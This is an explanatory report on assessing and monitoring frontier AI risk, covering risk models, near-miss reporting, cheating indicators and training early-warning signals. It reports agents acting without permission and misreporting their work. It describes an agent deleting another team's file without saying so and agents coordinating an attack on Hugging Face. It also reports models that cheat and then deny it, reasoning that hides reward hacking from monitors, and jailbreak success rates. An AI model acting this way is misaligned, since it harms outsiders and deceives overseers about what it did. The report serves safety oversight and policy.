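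Shared causes matter as much for AI as for diesel generators. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time, but if one underlying skill decides all three, it succeeds 50% of the time. Estimating these links takes a lot of work, because a risk model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs to consider and one with 10 has 45.

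Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for the outcomes that would validate a risk model defeats the model's purpose. They suggest testing single steps instead. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give some novices access to an AI model and measure how much better they do than the others at a hacking challenge. The result can show whether experts were right about that step, though not about the whole path to harm.

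### A system that keeps changing and an opponent who adapts

More data would narrow these gaps, but reactor precursors also differ in kind from new AI capabilities, because they are failures rather than successes. A reactor stays largely the same from year to year, so last year's failure rate for a pump is a good guide to this year's, while AI developers replace their systems every few months. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% by October 2025.

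If a model fails all of 100 attempts at a task, its success rate under those conditions is probably below 3%. We can infer little from this about its successor, and perhaps little about the same model with better tools or instructions. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) stress in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that tests can set only a lower bound on what a model can do, because testers can't be sure that they have drawn out its full abilities.

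The other difference is that attackers choose their path. An attacker would wait until a plant's second diesel generator is in maintenance, while a storm's timing doesn't depend on the maintenance schedule. Suppose there are three routes into a hospital's network, with success rates of 2%, 5% and 30%. An attacker who picks at random will succeed about 12% of the time, while one who knows the rates will succeed 30% of the time. If the hospital blocks the easiest route, the attacker switches to the next one and the risk falls to 5%.

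This makes it hard to score a capability in isolation. An AI model that raises success on the hardest route from 2% to 20% makes no difference to this attacker, who already has a better option, but one that raises it to 60% doubles the risk. Real attackers also change their methods. According to Murray and colleagues, the Cl0p ransomware group, once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data, now increasingly just steals it. A risk model based on the group's old sequence would include a step that the group often no longer needs.

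### Multiplying three uncertain steps

Wisakanto and colleagues give a simple formula for the probability of a harmful scenario:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Suppose experts can say only that each of the three probabilities lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The product could then be anywhere from $0.1^3 = 0.001$ to $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. This table compares that range with what analysts would get if they could count successes and attempts at each step, using 95% confidence intervals:

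| Evidence about each step | Range for each step | Range for the product |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion only | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.001 to 0.73 |
| 10 successes in 20 attempts | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| 500 successes in 1,000 attempts | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

Even 20 attempts per step would help a great deal. With 1,000 attempts, the highest estimate is about one and a half times the lowest, compared with more than 700 times for expert opinion.

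These ranges are pessimistic because they are calculated as if the errors at all three steps went in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated and every value from 0.1 to 0.9 were equally likely, the product would fall between about 0.015 and 0.37 in 90% of cases. But the errors are probably related, since someone who overestimates AI's abilities at one step is likely to do so at the others too.

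AI researchers disagree widely about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 researchers in which the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%.

### Thresholds for risk and for capabilities

Some industries compare their risk estimates directly with a limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

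A limit like this is of little use when the estimate runs from 0.001 to 0.73. If the limit were 0.01, an assessor could defend calling the risk either acceptable or unacceptable, and a company that wants to release a model would have a reason to prefer the low end. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to help work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and base most decisions on tests for those capabilities.

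This doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the choice of capabilities still depends on the risk model. But the company has to make that choice before it knows how a particular AI model will perform, so it is harder to adjust the estimate to allow a release.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes breaking each dangerous capability into *precursory capabilities* and sorting these into zones by how close they are to a red line, the level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about a precursory capability when internal tests first detected it, before releasing the model.

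The zones are ordered but have no probabilities attached, which is sensible because any probability estimates would be poor. The order still needs testing. Murray and colleagues note that different AI models may not pass the tasks in a benchmark (a standard set of tests) in the same order. If a model can reach the last zone without passing through an earlier one, the absence of a warning is weak evidence of safety.

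### Scoring AI risks in broad bands

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted risk assessment from the nuclear industry into a spreadsheet that works without precise probabilities. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they write scenarios that lead step by step to a harm. They consider harm from both competence, such as planning an attack, and incompetence, such as misreading a safety instruction.

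Each scenario gets one of nine likelihood levels, ranging from more than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, and one of six severity levels. The spreadsheet combines these into a risk level from 0 to 9. If assessors disagree widely, they compare their reasoning, and the final score uses the highest estimate that remains.

Assessors can use test results as evidence for a step, but they need to account for attackers trying more than once. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 97% chance of getting past it at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

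The summary for each part of the system shows only its highest risk level. This prevents averaging from hiding a severe scenario, but a part with one such scenario gets the same summary as a part with fifty. A separate table shows the difference by counting the scenarios at each level.

Specialists in risk assessment reviewed the method and liked its explicit scenarios and record of assumptions. Their reviews are evidence that the method is usable, but not that its scores are accurate. The spreadsheet was an early version undergoing its first user tests, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that different assessors may not get exactly the same absolute risk levels.

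### Estimating damage from cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organization SaferAI, went further and estimated damage in dollars. They modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, following a procedure described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model multiplies four factors:

$$\text{annual damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

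The researchers first used news reports, government data and case studies to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which tests models on real software flaws.

Human experts made these estimates for only one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. For the other eight kinds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

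The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so at least part of the reduction comes from the method.

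Human and simulated experts can be compared directly in the ransomware model, where their probabilities differed by only 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts often gave lower estimates, by up to 70%. The formula multiplies three such quantities, so if all three were 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. In practice, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was sometimes more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates.

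Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Some of the human estimates contained clear mistakes. For example, one was a third of the starting value, although AI should have raised it. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI. They also agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this isn't evidence of accuracy, because models trained on similar text can easily share a mistake. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the middle 90% of AI models' answers to the question about existential catastrophe ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave.

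The cyberattack models also leave out improvements in defense and assume that attackers can get around any safeguards in the AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help set priorities.

Work in 2026 has tried to account for more changing conditions. Jackson and colleagues describe a model that includes defenses in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each event depends on others. A standard network can't represent a feedback loop, such as attackers reacting to a new defense. It can also need many estimates, since an event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions requires 1,024 probabilities. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes to keep updating an AI system's estimated risk while monitoring it in use, and to limit how much risk each component may contribute. This would help with rapid change, but analysts would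 still need to know how the behavior they monitor relates to severe harm.

### Whether a crude model is better than none

Some safety engineers doubt that this kind of model suits software. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has long argued that software follows its instructions and causes accidents when those instructions are wrong for the situation, whereas a worn pump fails at random. In 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software registered the jolt of the landing legs unfolding as a touchdown and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both worked as designed, so failure rates for the separate parts would not have revealed the danger.

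Modern AI is even harder to divide into parts, because nobody wrote its instructions line by line. This is a serious objection to any model that gives an AI system a fixed chance of pursuing a harmful goal. The objection is weaker against the cyberattack models, in which AI is a tool that changes how often human attackers succeed, because researchers could in principle count those successes.

Defenders of risk models reply that nuclear models were also crude at first. Specialists disagreed by a factor of more than 100 about some scores in the first precursor study, but reviewers still found the scores reasonable for ranking events. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the NRC also relies on expert judgment.

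The reply is a good reason to build AI risk models, but a weaker reason to trust their rankings now. The early nuclear analysts had thousands of reports from plants that changed slowly, and could count failures for at least the first steps of each accident path. Even so, the low score they gave the stuck valve at Davis-Besse was a poor guide to the danger at similar plants. A ranking is reliable only if errors affect every scenario about equally. If human experts scored one kind of attack and simulated experts scored another, a tenfold difference between the scores might reflect only who made the estimates.

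### What developers can borrow now

AI developers can write out explicit sequences even if they can't yet quantify every step. A sequence can reveal a bottleneck, a step at which attackers usually fail without AI. Testing a new model on that step is more informative than measuring its general hacking skill.

They can also record the assumptions behind each step. Jackson and colleagues recommend noting the evidence and the level of confidence for each one, and reviewing it when something relevant changes instead of relying only on a fixed schedule. A record for an attack on a hospital might include these invented entries:

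| Assumption | Evidence | What would trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't find new flaws in the hospital's software | A model failed in 50 test attempts | A new model succeeds once |
| Few criminals can use a capable model without safeguards | No such model is freely available | A developer releases one |
| The hospital can restore its data within a day | Two recovery drills | A drill or a real attack takes longer |

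Outside reviewers can find mistakes that the analysts missed, as the owner of the La Crosse plant did in the first precursor study. The owner was checking the regulator's estimate, but AI developers usually assess their own models, so the reviewers need to be people who don't benefit from a low score. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that an organization should not both provide services to a developer and audit it. Some details of a risk model could help attackers, so developers could publish its structure and show the sensitive numbers only to trusted reviewers.

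Finally, developers can rank safeguards before estimating the total risk. Suppose trials show that one safeguard halves an attacker's chance of success at the first of three steps, and another cuts the chance at the last step by a third. The first safeguard reduces the risk from that sequence by 50% and the second by 33%, whether the starting risk was 0.001 or 0.73. The first is therefore the better choice if the two cost the same and attackers have no easy way around either. Whether it is worth its cost still depends on the total risk.

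## Reporting AI near misses and acting on them

AI developers have no validated risk model, but they can still collect reports of near misses, as factories do. They first have to define a near miss for an AI system.

### What counts as a near miss

A misbehaving deployed model, a blocked attempt at misuse or a surprising test result could each count as a near miss, depending on how much would have had to change for serious harm to follow.

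Many deployed models now work as agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes agents that added code to a project's main version without permission, or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. This is a nuisance in a hobby project, but in software that controls a hospital's drug pumps, it would be a near miss if someone caught the bad code just before it ran.

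A blocked misuse attempt is harder to classify. Most people who ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent couldn't make one even with an answer. The block prevented a disaster only if the person already had the skill and materials, and the developer rarely knows whether they did. The person may also keep trying after a refusal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports on a contest to get past models' safeguards. About 2.8% of the 5.7 million attempts worked, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once.

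Surprising test results range from an unexpectedly high score to a real attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had managed to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was an incident for Hugging Face rather than a near miss, but it was also a precursor if the outcome of concern is a catastrophe.

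The attack had its own precursors. It grew out of test runs that started on July 7, but OpenAI dated the earliest related activity to June 26. Anyone who had recognized that activity on the first day would have had 11 days to act before those runs began.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A single success proves that a model can do something, but measuring how often it tends to do it takes many runs under ordinary conditions. If an agent breaks into a forbidden system once in 1,000 runs, it has the ability, and it does so at a rate of around 0.1%. If it never does so in 1,000 runs, the rate under those conditions is probably below 0.3%, but the agent may still be able to do it if asked.

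OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) lists one warning of each kind. The Hugging Face attack showed what agents might do without permission, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this two weeks later. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

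These warnings need different responses. Restricting who can use a model keeps its abilities from criminals, but it doesn't stop an agent from misbehaving inside its developer's test environment. Training can make a model less inclined to misbehave, but its abilities remain available to anyone who gets past the safeguards.

The Hugging Face attack also provided evidence about the agents' capabilities. Wijk and his co-authors found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Testing the agents individually would therefore have underestimated what they could do as a group.

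### Who has to report what

Several reporting systems existed by late 2026, and they differ in whom they cover and what they collect. The AI Incident Database is a public collection that relies mostly on news stories. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has an agreement for sharing safety information among its members.

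| System | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | How fast | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, to the editors | Harm or near harm involving AI | No deadline | Events that never become public |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type | Near misses matter only if linked to a serious incident |
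| SB 53 | Developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Most events that injure nobody |
| RAISE Act | Large developers, to New York State | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Not yet in force |
| Frontier Model Forum | Members, to one another | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | No public deadline | No public record, and no duty on non-members |

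California's definition shows how much can fall outside these rules. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model or loss of control over it if someone dies or is injured. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside tests designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

An agent could therefore break into several companies without clearly triggering a report, whereas a US nuclear plant has to report many faults that hurt nobody. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. Google confirmed the break-ins in September, after an investigation by the Wall Street Journal (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*).

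Disclosure has been faster in other cases. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, both disclosed further incidents on the same day in August. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website.

### Counting use as well as incidents

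None of these systems pairs its incidents with a count of total use. Suppose a developer reports 10 incidents from 100 million agent runs in one year, and 20 from 400 million the next. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has halved. A regulator needs the rate to tell whether the agents have become more reliable, and the number to tell how often the public is exposed to harm. Developers could supply the total from the usage records they already keep.

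*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the nonprofit METR, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. These cases are useful for learning how agents misbehave, but they are almost no help in estimating how often, because even a carefully selected list of cases can't provide a rate.

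The study of coding agents does have a denominator, 8,600 real sessions. About 2% involved severe evasion of monitoring and about 2% involved severe misreporting of success, though some sessions may have involved both. At these rates, a million sessions would include about 20,000 severe cases of each kind. The sample may not be typical, but comparing that figure with the 44 catalogued incidents shows how little of this behavior reaches a public list.

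Even a measured rate depends on the detector. NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated tool to search agents' test records for cheating, and people then checked the cases it found. This check removed false positives but couldn't catch cases the tool had missed, so NIST warned against reading its figures as absolute claims about any model. NIST (2025) also urged other evaluators to look for cheating and share what they find.

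### Does cheating on small tasks predict serious harm?

The injury pyramid already has a counterpart in AI. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the claim that such cheating is a sign of worse trouble when the stakes are higher. The article covers Gray Swan's tracker, which measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks.

In the test described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini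 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

If one underlying cause, such as careless training, produced both small and large failures, models that cheat more should also do worse on other safety tests. Gray Swan's figures for three models from November 2026 fit this idea:

| Model | Cheating on ordinary tasks | Safeguards against chemical misuse fail | Safeguards against biological misuse fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
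| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but two of them come from the same company, so this is little more than a comparison of two developers. The table is also evidence against a fixed ratio, because Neon cheats ten times as often as Astra, while Neon's safeguards against biological misuse fail only about twice as often.

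Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recall in *AISN #79* that agents from both companies had hacked into other companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the UK institute also found that agents built on the two companies' models took unauthorized actions online.

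This doesn't refute the pyramid, because the incidents came months before the tracker and may have led the companies to train later models differently. These developers also build some of the most capable agents and test them on hacking, so they have more chances of a serious incident. For a similar reason, the study of American mines had to adjust for hours worked. A fair test for AI would compare each model's cheating rate before release with its serious incidents per million runs afterwards, which again requires knowing how much each model is used.

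### From a cheating rate to a chance of catastrophe

To turn a cheating rate into a risk, an analyst would multiply three numbers:

$$\text{expected catastrophes} = \text{runs} \times P(\text{cheat}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{cheat})$$

Gray Swan measured something like the middle term, but in scenarios its researchers wrote rather than in a sample of ordinary use. Its average can also hide different patterns. A model would score 8% if it always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or if it cheated 8% of the time in every scenario. Users could avoid the problem only in the first case.

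The last term is almost entirely unknown. Suppose a model does a billion runs a year and cheats in 0.8% of them, which makes 8 million cheats:

| Chance that one cheat causes a catastrophe | Expected catastrophes per year | Chance of a year without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.8 | 45% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.008 | 99.2% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.00008 | 99.99% |

The risk in the top row is 10,000 times that in the bottom row. But a year without a catastrophe is quite possible in every row, so the record so far isn't enough to tell which row is closest to the truth.

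The unknown chance that a cheat causes a catastrophe also varies between models. People give more authority to an agent they trust, so one that rarely cheats may end up running more dangerous systems. A model that cheated in 0.8% of runs would be about 13 times as risky per run as one that cheated in 62.8% if each of the first model's cheats were 1,000 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Cheating rates are still useful for choosing between two models for the same job, because a cheat by either would have roughly equal consequences.

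### When training spoils the indicator

Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The UK institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. When a model is going to fake a result, its reasoning often includes the plan to do so, which makes the reasoning a good leading indicator. But if training penalizes writing out such plans, the model may learn to leave them out and fake the result anyway.

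Google found evidence of this in a small training run that was not part of any product. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The detailed figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

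| Measure | Change over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking the task in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that hacking grew, with signs of it up 26%, while the model's reasoning contained 61% fewer words about it. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. For each sign of hacking, the model wrote about 69% fewer words about it (0.39 / 1.26 ≈ 0.31). A bonus for low injury rates can similarly reduce accident reports without reducing accidents.

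Google also did a comparison run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. This doesn't mean the penalty caused the extra hacking, because models can learn shortcuts during training anyway. Google noticed the problem because it had a second measure, taken from the solutions themselves. Any developer who relies on written reasoning also needs a second measure.

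Anthropic made a similar mistake on a model that it did release to some customers. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that the training signal for Claude Mythos Preview was exposed to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) It was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. Redwood considers the model's reasoning a much less reliable guide to its intentions as a result, though nobody has measured how much less reliable it is.

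### Two warnings that changed a release

Claude Mythos Preview also prompted one of the clearest responses to a capability warning. In April 2026 Anthropic found that the model was far better at hacking than its predecessors. It decided against a general release and, through a program called Project Glasswing, gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

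The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos had made a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The warning was therefore at least partly right. Restricting access also gave defenders a short head start before Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

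In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of how the model tended to behave. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI turned to improving the safety of future models.

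| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Large gain in hacking ability | More deception and more unauthorized action |
| Kind of evidence | What the model can do | What the model tends to do |
| Decision | Release to selected organizations only | No release |
| What came next | A similar model with safeguards, two months later | GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later |

In both cases, the people who saw the warning had the authority to act on it, unlike Bert Dunn at Babcock & Wilcox. They also acted before the product reached most customers, when changing course was easiest. But we can't tell whether either decision prevented any harm, because nobody observed what a general release would have done. We also can't tell from two publicized decisions how many weaker warnings developers overrode.

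A comparison with the previous model is a convenient trigger because the developer already has the earlier scores. It works badly if the previous model was also unsafe, so the developer needs a fixed minimum as well. OpenAI's Critical threshold is closer to a preset rule, because reaching it requires stronger safeguards however earlier models performed.

Holding back a release protects customers, but agents can still harm outsiders during testing, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. To address that danger, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and began monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and a process for disclosing incidents.

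### Would an INPO for AI work?

The case for an industry body like INPO rests partly on how few companies build the most capable models. Their chief executives could meet in one room, as the heads of the nuclear utilities did. The AI companies also share a reputation. Hiscott and colleagues report that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face attack, and new rules would bind every developer, not just OpenAI.

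Parts of such a body already exist. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It resembles INPO's plant visits, except that the assessors don't come from rival developers and so can't take good ideas back to them.

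Access also depends on the company. Wijk and his co-authors spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI first planned for two days, then invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps, which is a good sign of cooperation. But the agreed scope did not include earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation.

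Competition is a much bigger obstacle than it was for INPO. In 1979 most American utilities served separate territories, so a plant lost no customers by helping another. An AI developer that reveals how an agent misbehaved may also reveal how it trains its models, and one that delays a release may lose customers to a rival within weeks. *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement by OpenAI, proposes shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's argument that a company holding back alone can fall behind its competitors, and notes that the proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass the check.

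Antitrust law makes it harder for AI companies to act together on near misses. Competitors generally may not agree to limit what they sell, and a pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement even if its purpose is safety. Sharing incident reports is much easier to defend, provided that companies leave out prices and launch plans.

An AI body would also lack the backing that INPO had from the NRC and the utilities' insurer. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest developers. A company with poor grades could leave, and developers in other countries might never join.

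I think a body that graded companies and told them when to stop would probably fail without a regulator's backing. A body that only collected incident reports and usage counts is more realistic. It could remove company names before sharing reports, as NASA does for airlines. Developers would benefit from joining because a weakness in one company's test environment may exist in another's. Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The causes may have differed, but a prompt report of the May incident could have given OpenAI up to two months to check its own tests.

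## Looking for statistical warnings in AI training and capability trends

Tests and incident reports reveal a dangerous ability only once a model has it. If AI showed critical slowing down, developers might see a change in their measurements beforehand, as the researchers at Peter Lake did. That would require something in AI to recover more and more slowly from small disturbances before the ability appeared.

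### What would take the place of the lake

An AI model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In each step of training, a computer runs the network on a batch of examples, measures its error (the *loss*) and changes the weights slightly to reduce it.

| Part of the theory | Lake | One training run | Successive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variable | Amount of algae | The weights, or a summary such as the loss | Score on a set of tests |
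| Restoring force | Zooplankton that eat extra algae | The pull of training toward lower loss | None |
| Slow driver | Phosphorus | Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step | More computing power and better methods |
| Noise | Weather | Random choice of examples for each batch | Differences between developers and between tests |

The theory fits training only loosely, even within one run. It describes a system that stays near a stable equilibrium, whereas training keeps changing the weights. Long plateaus in the loss come closest to this, but researchers still disagree about what to measure during them. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) describes an agreed state variable as elusive and proposes its own. Developers also often change the step size during a run, which changes the strength of the noise and so distorts the variance.

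The usual formulas for variance and autocorrelation may also apply to the wrong type of threshold. They are derived from a fold bifurcation, but *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) puts grokking, the best-studied abrupt change in training, in a different class.

### Two abrupt changes in training

In *grokking*, a neural network suddenly generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks that learned modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks soon got every training example right but did little better than chance on new sums. Much later, their accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

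*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports that Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside such networks in 2023 and found that the mechanism for the general solution had grown gradually during the plateau. Grokking may have little to do with commercial models, though. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that attempts to observe it in realistic settings had so far failed.

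The other well-known case does occur in ordinary language models. An attention head is a component that draws on earlier parts of the text. An *induction head* is one that finds the last place where the current word appeared and copies what came next, so after "Bert Dunn" has appeared once, a second "Bert" makes "Dunn" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 34 models over the course of training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and the models' use of earlier text improved sharply at the same time. The loss curve also showed a small bump, but it coincided with the change and so gave no warning of it.

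Some apparent jumps come from the way people score a test. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right. If its accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that reported jumps in ability were artifacts of this kind. But researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures, such as the loss on individual examples.

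### Signals before the change

Three studies tested signals that might precede such changes. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measured how clearly a network's internal representations separate different answers. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much swapping two training batches changes the result, which indicates how curved the loss is around the current weights. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, watched for the previous-token head, a simpler component that induction heads depend on.

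| Signal | What it preceded | Models | Lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of answers | Grokking | One-layer network, 8 runs | 950 steps on average, out of about 5,100 | Not measured |
| Effect of batch order | Grokking | 150,000 to 1.5 million parameters, 27 runs | 200 to 112,000 steps, but no signal in one run | Not measured |
| Previous-token head | Induction heads | Two-layer models, 30 runs | 975 steps (median), about 15% of training | None in 15 runs, but 10 out of 10 in a harder test |

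These models are tiny. A model with a trillion parameters would be more than 600,000 times the size of Xu's largest. None of the three studies tested a dangerous capability.

The two grokking studies share the weakness of studies that look only at lakes that collapsed, since all eight of Golwala's main runs grokked. When Golwala cut the size of the training steps right after the signal appeared, two of three runs did not grok, so the signal doesn't guarantee grokking. The signal's lead time also depended on the amount of training data. It fell to zero when the network trained on half of all possible sums, and in a run with 40% the signal came 500 steps late.

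Xu reports no false positives in six comparison runs, but this means only that those runs did not grok. The signal may still have appeared in them. In Xu's earlier arithmetic experiments, curvature rose 30- to 50-fold in runs that did not grok. A tenfold rise counts as a warning if the measure also exceeds a fixed minimum, so some of those runs might have given false alarms.

Howe did the most careful test, with 33 comparison runs that could not develop induction heads, for example because their training text contained no repetition. In a simple artificial language, the previous-token head never formed in such runs. Howe then designed a language in which the head was useful for something else, and it formed in all ten comparison runs, giving a false alarm each time. When the warning also required a slight improvement in copying, there were no false alarms in any of the 33 runs, although that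 result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

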